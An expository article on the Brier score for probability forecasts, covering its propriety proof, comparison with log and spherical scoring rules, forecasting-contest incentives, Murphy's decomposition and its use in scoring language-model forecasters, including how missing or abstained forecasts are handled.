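# The Brier score: scoring probability forecasts over two or more outcomes, and scoring a forecaster who declines to answer

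## Probability forecasts and the squared-error score

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. It is named after Glenn W. Brier, a statistician at the U.S. Weather Bureau who published it in 1950. Meteorologists still use it, as do people who run forecasting tournaments or test language models on questions about future events.

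### What a probability forecast is

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The event must be defined precisely enough that nobody can later dispute whether it occurred. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI forecasting systems, therefore builds each question from a yes-or-no statement and a resolution rule that names the source that settles the outcome. A forecast of simply "rain" counts as a probability of 1, and "no rain" counts as a probability of 0.

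Between those two extremes, a single outcome cannot show that a forecast was right or wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound, because it gave dry weather a 30% chance, and things with a 30% chance happen often. Rain would not have shown that the forecast was right either, since it would also have been consistent with a forecast of 55% or 95%. UCAR (2018), a consortium of American universities that do atmospheric research, teaches that one observation cannot verify a probability forecast, and that rare events need more data than common ones.

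A collection of probability forecasts can be checked against how often the event happens. MetEd's *Ensembles Lessons*, a course for weather forecasters, gives the example of a 50% chance of more than half an inch of rain. Over a long enough time and a large enough area, that much rain should fall in about half the cases. If it falls in a fifth of them, something is wrong with the forecasts, even though no single one of them was a mistake.

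The simplest way to grade a collection of forecasts is to count how often the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happened, but this discards most of the information in the forecasts. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes-or-no prediction but express very different confidence. Under this method, both forecasts get full marks if the event happens and none if it does not.

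### The score for a single event

Write p for the probability that the forecaster states and y for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The single-event form of the Brier score is

(p − y)²

and the score for a set of questions is the plain average of these squares. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1, which goes to a forecaster who was certain and wrong. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, whatever happens.

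Squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately more than small ones. Li and colleagues contrast forecasts of 0.95 and 0.55. If the event happens, the 0.95 forecast scores 0.0025 and the 0.55 forecast scores 0.2025. If it does not, they score 0.9025 and 0.3025. The 0.95 forecast is therefore better by 0.2 when the event happens and worse by 0.6 when it does not.

The average matters because the score on one question is mostly luck. If the chance of rain is 70% every day, a forecaster who always says 70% has better probabilities than one who always says 90%. But the second forecaster gets the better score whenever it rains, 0.01 against 0.09, and so will probably come out ahead on any given day. On dry days the first forecaster does better, with 0.49 against 0.81. In the long run the first averages 0.21 and the second 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%.

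If the days are independent, the 90% forecaster still has about a 15% chance of leading after ten days and a 23% chance of being tied, but only about a 1% chance of leading after a hundred days. It takes many more questions to tell forecasters apart when their probabilities are closer together.

### What Brier proposed in 1950

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that the forecast with the best grade under an arbitrary system may not be the most useful one. The forecaster can then ignore the system or "let it do the forecasting for him". Brier called the second course "hedging" and "playing the system". The forecaster announces something other than what he expects, because working out how a forecast will score is often easier than working out the weather.

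A forecaster's belief, q, is the probability the forecaster actually holds, and the report, p, is the probability the forecaster states. Hedging, in Brier's sense, is a gap between the two. Brier doubted that any verification scheme could, in general, completely avoid influencing forecasters badly, but he thought it might be possible for probability forecasts. Statisticians now call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and Brier's rule is proper.

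Brier's formula covers any number of outcomes. The forecaster lists outcomes of which exactly one must occur and gives each a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The scorer marks the outcome that occurred with a 1 and the rest with a 0, squares the difference between each outcome's probability and its mark, and adds up the squares. The score is the average of these sums over all occasions. For rain, this sum form has two terms, one for "rain" and one for "no rain".

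Brier applied the score to ten actual forecasts and got 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the base rate, the overall frequency of an outcome in a set of questions, was 30%. A forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42. Nobody knows the base rate of a coming period in advance, and Brier noted that in practice such a forecaster would use past climate records. If the forecaster had said 20% every time based on those records, the score would have been 0.44. The actual forecasts had less than half the error of either constant forecast, but ten occasions are far too few to establish much about whoever made them.

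Brier also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies in a longer series of 85 forecasts. Rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and 7% of those below 20%. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and this forecaster was poorly calibrated at high probabilities. Brier advised adjusting the scale. He also wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

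By then the Weather Bureau had been using the score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, and some of the first reactions were critical. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at "finding so little ability to call for precipitation with much certainty", but he acknowledged that a few questions about the method needed further study.

### Two scales and two directions

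Later writers mostly dropped the second term for yes-or-no events, since it adds no information. If the forecast for rain misses by 0.3, the forecast for no rain also misses by 0.3. With two outcomes, the sum form is therefore exactly twice the single-event form, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows algebraically. Both versions are called the "Brier score".

| Forecast of rain | What happened | Single-event form (0 to 1) | Sum form (0 to 2) |
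|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Rain | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | Rain | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% | Either | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | No rain | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 100% | No rain | 1 | 2 |

With two outcomes, a score of 0.4 is worse than the score for always forecasting 50% if the scale runs from 0 to 1, but better if it runs from 0 to 2. One widely available function in the statistical language R adds to the confusion. The University of Virginia Library notes that the function computes the many-outcome version and then halves it by default, to bring it back to the range from 0 to 1.

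Research on language models uses both scales. Li and colleagues put 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, to six models. They report the single-event form, and their best model scored 0.183 on the later questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also takes its questions from Polymarket but reports the sum form, and its best model scored 0.546. Halving the second score would not make the two comparable, because 190 of the 230 events in that test had more than two possible outcomes, and spreading probability evenly over the options scored 0.771 on average. To interpret a Brier score, a reader needs to know its scale and what an uninformed forecaster would have scored on the same questions.

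Some papers also reverse the direction so that higher scores are better. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average single-event score, expressed as a percentage. Perfect foresight earns 100%, constant 50% forecasts earn 50%, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome every time earns 0%. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes an index of about 71%. The index differs from the share of questions answered correctly. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that does not favors the correct outcome every time, but has an index of 51%. Other authors put a minus sign in front of the score or subtract it from 1, which is convenient for training programs that maximize a score. Below, "Brier score" means a loss, with low scores good, unless otherwise stated.

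### Language models as forecasters

Testers can prompt a language model for a probability. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a basic prompt containing a question and a request for an estimate between 0% and 100% in a fixed format. The estimate is scored with the same formula as a meteorologist's forecast. Testing a model is harder, though, because its training data may contain the outcome, so testers use either events that have not happened yet or past events from after the training data ends.

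ForecastBench takes the first approach and compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

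A language model's answer can lack a forecast in two ways. An abstention is a deliberate choice not to give one. An unusable forecast is an output from which no valid probability can be read, whatever the model intended.

Schoenegger and colleagues put 100 questions to four models under 38 different prompts, and 419 of the 15,200 forecasts were missing. The rate ranged from 0.76% for Llama 3.1 405B to 4.32% for GPT-4o. The models declined far more often under a prompt that told them to give no forecast if they believed they could not forecast the question. That prompt accounted for 38% of all refusals, or about 160 in 400 attempts, compared with fewer than 2 in 100 under the other prompts.

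Unusable forecasts can be even more common. Ye and colleagues count an output as unusable if their software cannot parse it or if it gives no outcome a positive probability. Claude Opus 4.8 had no failures in any of their three settings, each with 3,188 scheduled forecasts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b produced unusable outputs 19.45% of the time when it researched each question from scratch with search tools, but none when it answered in a single call without tools. The questions and dates were the same in both settings, so doubt about the questions can hardly explain the difference. In the tests by Li and colleagues, parsing failures left Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1,152 scored forecasts on the later questions, while the other five models each had 1,501 or 1,502.

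The formula can't be computed without a forecast p, so whoever averages the scores must either leave out questions with no forecast or assign them a default score. This choice affects almost one in five questions for gpt-oss-120b with search tools.

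## Why honest probabilities score best, and how other scoring rules differ

A forecaster who may decline a question has to compare the default score for declining with the expected score for answering. The expected score depends on the forecaster's belief q and report p, and it is best when p equals q.

### The proof for a yes-or-no event

A forecaster who believes that rain has probability q expects a loss of (1 − p)² with probability q and a loss of p² with probability 1 − q. The expected loss is therefore

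q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying this out leaves p² − 2pq + q, which is the same as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report p appears only in the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals the belief q and positive otherwise. Any gap between report and belief therefore makes the expected score worse, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The other term, q(1 − q), is the loss that even an honest forecaster expects. It is zero when the forecaster is certain and largest, at 0.25, when the belief is 50%.

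A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 60% or 80% raises it to 0.22, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Moving the report closer to the belief always lowers the expected loss, but only slightly when the two are already close. Reporting 72% instead of 70%, for example, adds only 0.0004.

The proof concerns the score forecasters expect given their own beliefs, so it holds even if those beliefs are badly wrong. If it rains on 40% of the days in question, a forecaster who sincerely says 70% will average 0.33, when saying 40% would have averaged 0.24. A proper rule removes any reason to report a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. It cannot correct a mistaken belief, but it gives forecasters a reason to improve their beliefs, since more accurate ones lead to lower losses.

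### Why the errors have to be squared

The absolute error, |p − y|, also runs from 0 to 1 and is easier to explain than its square. But for a forecaster whose belief is q, its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at one end. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that the best report is 1 for any belief above 50% and 0 for any belief below it. At a 70% belief in rain, an honest forecaster expects an absolute error of 0.42, while one who forecasts rain with certainty expects only 0.30.

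Buja and colleagues consider the distance raised to any positive power and find that only the square is proper. Powers below two reward exaggeration, while powers above two penalize large errors so heavily that forecasters score best by reporting probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. For a belief of 70%, the best report is about 84% if the power is 1.5, 60% if it is 3 and 57% if it is 4.

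Counting correct calls is proper, but not strictly, since someone who believes 70% would lose nothing by saying 51% or 99%.

### The convex function behind every proper rule

The square is the only power of the distance that gives a proper rule, but many proper rules don't use a power of the distance. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper rule comes from a convex function, a curve that bends upward like a bowl, and every convex function yields a proper rule. McCarthy described proper rules in 1956 for events with a finite number of outcomes, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; published in a journal in 2007) extended the result to forecasts of almost any kind of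 quantity.

Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so the Brier score becomes −(p − y)². A report of 70% then earns −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is q, the expected reward is the average of those two numbers, weighted by q and 1 − q. As q goes from 0 to 1, the expected reward rises in a straight line from −0.49 to −0.09. Every other report has its own line, and the forecaster does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at q. These highest points form the convex function, because the upper edge of any collection of straight lines is convex.

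Under a proper rule, the line for a report of 70% must reach the edge at a belief of 70%, because no other report can do better there. It is therefore a tangent to the curve at that point. The argument also works in reverse, as a recipe for new rules. Draw any convex curve G and find its tangent at the reported probability p. If the event happens, pay the forecaster the height of the tangent at 1, and if it does not, pay the height at 0. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so no report can beat the honest one. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report does strictly worse. Writing G′(p) for the slope at p, the rewards are

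G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens

G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not

The curve for the Brier score is G(p) = −p(1 − p), which has slope 2p − 1. Putting these into the two formulas gives −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. The penalty for reporting p when you believe q is the gap at q between the curve and the tangent drawn at p, which is (p − q)². For example, if you believe 50% but report 70%, the tangent is at −0.29 and the curve is at −0.25, so the penalty is 0.04. For the sum form with any number of outcomes, G is the sum of the squared probabilities minus 1.

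### The logarithmic and spherical scores

The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As a loss, it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. For a yes-or-no event, the expected loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest where q/p equals (1 − q)/(1 − p), which happens only at p = q. The convex function is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon entropy, information theory's standard measure of uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery trace the rule back at least to a paper by Good in 1952.

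The spherical score is a reward, so higher scores are better. For a forecast of p and 1 − p on two outcomes, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, write it as the probability given to what happened, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). If the forecast is an arrow with coordinates p and 1 − p, the division sets the arrow's length to 1, so its tip lies on a circle, or on a sphere if there are three outcomes. The expected reward is the length of the arrow for the forecaster's belief times the cosine of the angle between belief and report, so it is highest when the two arrows point the same way.

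| Probability given to what happened | Brier loss (single-event form) | Log loss | Spherical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite | 0 |

The rules differ most in the bottom rows. For an event that happens, cutting the forecast from 10% to 1% doubles the log loss but raises the Brier loss by only about a fifth. Cutting it from 1% to 0% adds 0.02 to the Brier loss and makes the log loss infinite. With more than two outcomes, the log score still depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, but the Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster divided the rest among the other outcomes.

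### What sets the quadratic rule apart

Propriety alone cannot justify choosing the Brier score over these alternatives. The economist Reinhard Selten wanted a way to compare theories that make probabilistic predictions about experiments. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), he showed that only the quadratic rule has a certain set of four properties, apart from shifts and positive rescalings of its scale. One of the properties is propriety. Two others require that the score stay the same when the outcomes are reordered and when an outcome with zero forecast probability is added.

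The remaining axiom, neutrality, requires that when one of two theories is correct, the expected loss from relying on the wrong one is the same whichever is correct. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.24 both for reporting 1% when the true probability is 50% and for reporting 50% when it is 1%. The log score is not neutral, since the same two mistakes give expected losses of 1.61 and 0.64. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result of Savage's that explains why neutrality is so restrictive. With two outcomes, if a proper rule's penalty for misreporting is symmetric in this way, it must be proportional to (p − q)².

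Neutrality is reasonable for someone comparing two theories without favoring either in advance, but less attractive to someone responsible for flood warnings. Forecasting a 1% risk of flooding when the true risk is 50% could leave a town unprepared, whereas forecasting 50% when the true risk is 1% leads to wasted sandbags. Anyone who thinks the first error is worse has a reason to reject the axiom, and with it Selten's argument for the quadratic rule.

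### Scores as averages over decisions

People often use a forecast to decide whether to act, and how high the probability has to be depends on the losses from the possible mistakes. Suppose the loss is c for acting needlessly and 1 − c for failing to act when the event happens. For someone with belief q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from acting and q(1 − c) from not acting, so acting is better whenever q is greater than the threshold c. A road crew might salt the roads at a 10% chance of ice, while the organizers of an outdoor concert might cancel only at a 90% chance of storms.

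If a population has one person for every threshold between 0 and 1, and everyone relies on the same 70% forecast of rain, those with thresholds below 70% act. If the day stays dry, they have acted needlessly, and the average cost across the whole population is 0.7²/2 = 0.245. If it rains, those with thresholds above 70% are unprepared, and the average cost is 0.3²/2 = 0.045. Doubling these averages gives 0.49 and 0.09, the two possible Brier scores of a 70% forecast. The single-event Brier score is therefore twice the average cost of relying on the forecast, with every threshold counting equally.

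Gneiting and Raftery present a 1989 theorem by Schervish under which essentially every proper rule is an average of this kind, and the rules differ only in how much weight each threshold gets. This gives another way to see why honest probabilities score best. If a forecaster who believes 70% reports 90%, the only people who change their decisions are those with thresholds between 70% and 90%. They now act, although by the forecaster's own belief they should not. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight, because any misreport then misleads people whose thresholds have weight. Counting correct calls puts all the weight on the 50% threshold, so exaggerating from 70% to 90% doesn't change the score.

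The log score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. Small misreports near 0 or 1 therefore add more to the expected log loss than misreports of the same size near 50%. Reporting 52% when you believe 50% adds 0.0008 to the expected log loss, and reporting 12% when you believe 10% adds 0.0020. Either misreport adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier loss.

Weighting all thresholds equally, as the Brier score does, is also a choice. Baranovski (2026) points out in *One Curve, Different Weights* that the score counts a threshold of 90% as much as one of 5%, even for a decision maker who uses only one of them. A hospital that treats every patient with a risk above 5% may care little whether a model can tell a 60% risk from an 80% risk, but that ability still affects the model's Brier score.

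Buja and colleagues address this with the beta family of scoring rules, in which the weight on a threshold c is

c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1)

and the scorer chooses α and β. If the event happens, the loss is the weighted total of 1 − c over all thresholds above the report. If it does not, the loss is the weighted total of c over all thresholds below the report. Setting both parameters to 1 makes the weights equal and gives the Brier score, apart from a constant factor. Setting both to 0 gives the log score. The family also includes a rule that Buja and colleagues derived from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak predictors.

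| Rule | α and β | Weight on a 1% threshold, relative to a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss | −1/2 | 127 |
| Log score | 0 | 25 |
| Brier score | 1 | 1 |
| Beta(2,2) | 2 | 0.04 |
| Counting correct calls | Both approach infinity | 0 |

Unequal parameters shift the weight toward lower or higher thresholds. The average threshold under Beta(2,8), one of the rules that Turtel and colleagues tested, is 20%, which would suit users who act on fairly small risks. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50%.

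Under every strictly proper rule in the family, a forecaster with a definite belief expects the best score from reporting that belief. The choice of rule matters when the forecasts are imperfect, because the weights determine which errors are penalized most. Buja and colleagues expect adjusting the weights to help most when a statistical model is too simple to match the true probabilities everywhere, since the model will then fit best where the weights are largest. The choice can also matter for large, flexible models. When Turtel and colleagues used five proper rules to train the same language model, the resulting forecasters differed in calibration.

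### Jewson's objection

Equal weights can produce rankings that seem plainly wrong. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) considers an event with a 10% chance of happening and two forecasters, one who always says 0% and one who always says 25%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1000 | Infinite |
| 10% (correct) | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 25% | 0.1125 | 0.398 |

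The 0% forecast gets the better Brier score because it is 10 percentage points from the true chance, while the 25% forecast is 15 points away. Jewson calls the 0% forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens once in every ten trials, but the 25% forecast correctly describes the event as fairly unlikely. Likewise, if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson thinks that people judge small probabilities by their ratios instead of their differences, and no finite ratio separates zero from a positive probability.

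Jewson concludes that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with the likelihood, which is the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole series of observed outcomes. If the errors are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities given to each outcome, and its logarithm is the log score added up over the series. The likelihood is the standard measure in classical statistics of how well a distribution fits data. Jewson considers it simpler than the Brier score, because the better forecast is the one that gave the observed data a higher probability. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets a likelihood of zero if it happens.

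The example is consistent with the proof of propriety, because the correct forecast of 10% beats both of the wrong ones. Propriety guarantees that the correct forecast has the best expected score, but it doesn't determine how the wrong forecasts rank. Jewson also worries that the Brier score will encourage forecasters to say zero too often. A forecaster who believes 10% still expects a worse score from saying 0%, though the difference can be tiny for rarer events. Rounding a believed chance of 1 in 1,000 down to zero worsens the expected score by one millionth of a point.

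Jewson's argument concerns users who do not know in advance which decisions they will face. The 0% forecast misleads people with thresholds below 10%, who should act and do not, while the 25% forecast misleads people with thresholds between 10% and 25%, who act and should not. If all thresholds are weighted equally, the 25% forecast does worse because it misleads people across a wider range. The log score weights thresholds near zero so heavily that the loss from the 0% forecast has no limit. If a missed flood costs a town a thousand times as much as a false alarm, the town should act at a risk of about 0.1%, and the 0% forecast is much worse for it. But the 0% forecast does no harm to someone who takes an umbrella at 20%, whereas the 25% forecast leads them to carry one unnecessarily. Jewson's intuition therefore holds for users like the town, but not for everyone.

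The likelihood is also less reliable at detecting false forecasts of zero than Jewson suggests. Jewson says it favors the 25% forecast in all samples, but it does so only if the event happens at least once. If the event never happens, the 0% forecast has a perfect likelihood of 1. An event with a 10% chance has a 35% chance of never happening over ten independent occasions. The event with a 1 in 1,000 chance has about a 90% chance of never happening over a hundred. If it doesn't happen, the log score will rank the forecast of zero first.

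A forecaster who answers 999 questions almost perfectly but gives 0% to one event that then occurs has an infinite average log loss, which is worse than that of someone who answers 50% to every question. The zero could be a typing error or the result of rounding 0.4% to a whole number. Under the Brier score, the same mistake adds 0.001 to the average. The main argument for a bounded loss is that a rare error, even a bad one, cannot outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record.

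Users of the log score usually deal with the problem by limiting how extreme a forecast can be. Turtel and colleagues restricted every probability to the range from 0.1% to 99.9%, which caps the log loss at about 6.9. A minimum of 0.01% would have capped it at about 9.2. The penalty for assigning 0% to an outcome that happens then depends on the minimum the tester chose, and a forecaster whose belief is below that minimum gains nothing by reporting it exactly.

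### When only first place counts

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report honestly if they want the best expected score, but they may not want that when their pay depends on the score. A report of 50% then guarantees a fixed payment, while the payment for a report of 70% depends on the outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% but dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50%, accepting a slightly worse expected score for a more predictable one.

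Contests push many forecasters to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who compete on a single event, with a prize for the better score. One believes the event has an 80% chance, and the other believes 90%. If both are honest, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. If the 80% forecaster reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, so by their own belief their chance of winning rises to 80%. The exaggeration makes their expected Brier loss worse by 0.0225, but the prize depends only on who scores better.

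Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own scores. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. Witkowski and colleagues describe a similar strategy used by Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Landgraf modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

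This problem does not always shrink as the number of questions grows, although contest organizers have often assumed that it does because luck matters less in a long contest. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, showing that a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to be too cautious. In their main example, one contestant knows the true probability of every event, and the others know nothing and believe 50%. When everyone else reports honestly or nearly so, the informed contestant improves the chance of winning by reporting halfway between the truth and 50%. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead.

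Suppose, for example, that an informed contestant knows the likelier outcome of every event, which always has a 90% chance, and that a single rival always says 50%. If the contestant honestly reports 90% for the likelier outcome each time, they beat the rival when that outcome happens in more than 70% of the events. If they report only 70%, they need it to happen in more than 60%. Over ten events, reporting 70% instead of 90% raises their chance of winning from about 96% to about 99%, counting ties as half a win, even though it worsens their expected Brier loss from 0.09 to 0.13.

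Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will still be approximately honest if each is uncertain enough about the other's quality and about the outcomes. They expect this to apply when there are not too many events, as in geopolitical tournaments. With many events, differences in skill become obvious, and the weaker forecaster no longer has a realistic chance of winning.

No contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty the strictly best strategy in every situation. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by noting that such a contest has only a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some changes to a report will make no difference to who wins. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two contestants and one event, each contestant's chance is one half plus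 half of the difference (their score minus the rival's), where the score is 1 − (p − y)². Contestants can't change the rival's score, so they maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score, which requires an honest report. Attitudes to risk don't matter, since everyone prefers a higher chance of the prize.

However, the less accurate forecaster often wins. If the forecasters who believe 80% and 90% enter this lottery and the event happens, the 90% forecaster has only a 51.5% chance of winning. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as the contestants believe the events are independent.

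## What a Brier score reveals about calibration, skill and question difficulty

Two forecasters with the same Brier score can have different weaknesses. One may be good at telling wet days from dry ones but state probabilities that are too extreme, while the other states well-calibrated probabilities but can hardly tell the days apart. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms, one for each of these weaknesses and one for the base rate of the event.

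### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose a forecaster says 80% on ten days, seven of which turn out rainy, and 20% on ten other days, three of which turn out rainy. The base rate is 50%, since it rained on ten of the twenty days. Murphy's formula is

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The forecaster said 80% when the frequency was 70%, and 20% when it was 30%, so both gaps are 0.1 and the calibration error is 0.01. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. Both 70% and 30% differ from the 50% base rate by 0.2, so resolution is 0.04. Uncertainty is the base rate times (1 − the base rate), which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score is therefore 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

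Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same result:

| Forecast | Loss on rainy days | Loss on dry days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 × 0.04 = 0.28 | 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 | 7 × 0.04 = 0.28 | 2.20 |

The total loss is 4.40 over twenty days, an average of 0.22.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the formula by comparing three sets of forecasts. The forecasts as issued score 0.22. If the forecaster had said 70% instead of 80% and 30% instead of 20%, matching the observed frequencies, the score would have been 0.21. Saying 50%, the base rate, every day would have scored 0.25. Calibration error is the 0.01 that the wrong probabilities added to the score, and resolution is the 0.04 by which the corrected forecasts beat the base rate.

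Resolution depends only on how the forecaster sorts the days, so it is the same even if the labels are backwards. If it had rained on three of the 80% days and seven of the 20% days, resolution would still be 0.04, but the calibration error would be 0.25 and the score 0.46. Anyone who noticed the pattern could fix these forecasts by swapping the labels. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always improve calibration in principle, but cannot improve resolution.

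Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of expertise. Someone who knows nothing about the weather except how often it rains can be well calibrated by giving the base rate every day. A forecaster doesn't even need the base rate. In 1998 Foster and Vohra found a way to generate forecasts that become calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes are. For this reason, *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) looks for expertise in how a forecaster sorts the cases. It subtracts resolution from uncertainty to get the refinement score, which is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 in the rain example.

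The individual terms can show where a forecaster should improve. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through 64 forecasts that use only the probabilities 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Their score is 0.199, with a calibration error of 0.012, a resolution of 0.061 and an uncertainty of 0.249. About two thirds of the calibration error comes from the eight forecasts of 0%, because two of those events happened.

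### Small samples and bins

With only ten days per forecast, luck has a large effect on the terms. Even if the true chances of rain were exactly 80% and 20%, the calibration error over groups this small would average 0.016, because it usually wouldn't rain on exactly eight days out of ten. The error of 0.01 in the rain example is smaller, so it is no evidence that the forecaster was miscalibrated. Switching to 70% and 30% might make the next twenty forecasts worse. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that this is a general problem, and that the decomposition overestimates how much recalibration could improve a forecaster's score.

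The problem is worst when every forecast is different. If a model gives a thousand events a thousand different probabilities, such as 61.3% and 61.4%, each probability applies to only one event, so its observed frequency is always 0% or 100%. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, the calibration error then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, whatever the forecaster's ability.

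Analysts usually deal with this by grouping similar forecasts into bins, for example all those between 60% and 100%. Siegert explains that this amounts to replacing every forecast with the average for its bin. The three terms then add up to the score of the replacements, which can be better or worse than the real score. Suppose two forecasters each say 70% on ten days and 90% on ten others, and all twenty forecasts go into one bin:

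| | Rain after 70% forecasts | Rain after 90% forecasts | Real score | Score after binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Forecaster B | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

In both cases the average forecast is 80% and it rained on 80% of the days, so both forecasters appear perfectly calibrated. Binning hides both A's ability to tell the two kinds of day apart and B's calibration error of 0.04.

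In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe make the sum exact again by adding two terms for variation within the bins. They tested the effect on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the sum of the usual three terms exceeded the real score by as much as 25%. Narrower bins reduce the discrepancy but contain fewer forecasts, so luck affects the observed frequencies more.

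Stephenson and colleagues include the extra terms in resolution, while Siegert's method includes them in the calibration error, so two analysts can report different values of each for the same forecasts. Analysts can avoid choosing bins by using isotonic regression, which estimates the observed frequency as a series of steps that never go down as the forecast goes up.

### Skill scores

A skill score measures how much of a simple reference forecast's error the forecaster removes:

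skill score = 1 − BS / BS_ref

Here BS is the forecaster's Brier score and BS_ref is the reference's score on the same questions. The rain forecaster's skill score against the base rate is 1 − 0.22/0.25 = 0.12, or 12%. The single-event and sum forms give the same result because the factor of two cancels. As the University of Virginia Library explains, a skill score of 1 means perfect forecasts and 0 means no improvement on the reference, while negative scores have no lower limit. The forecaster with the labels backwards would get −0.84.

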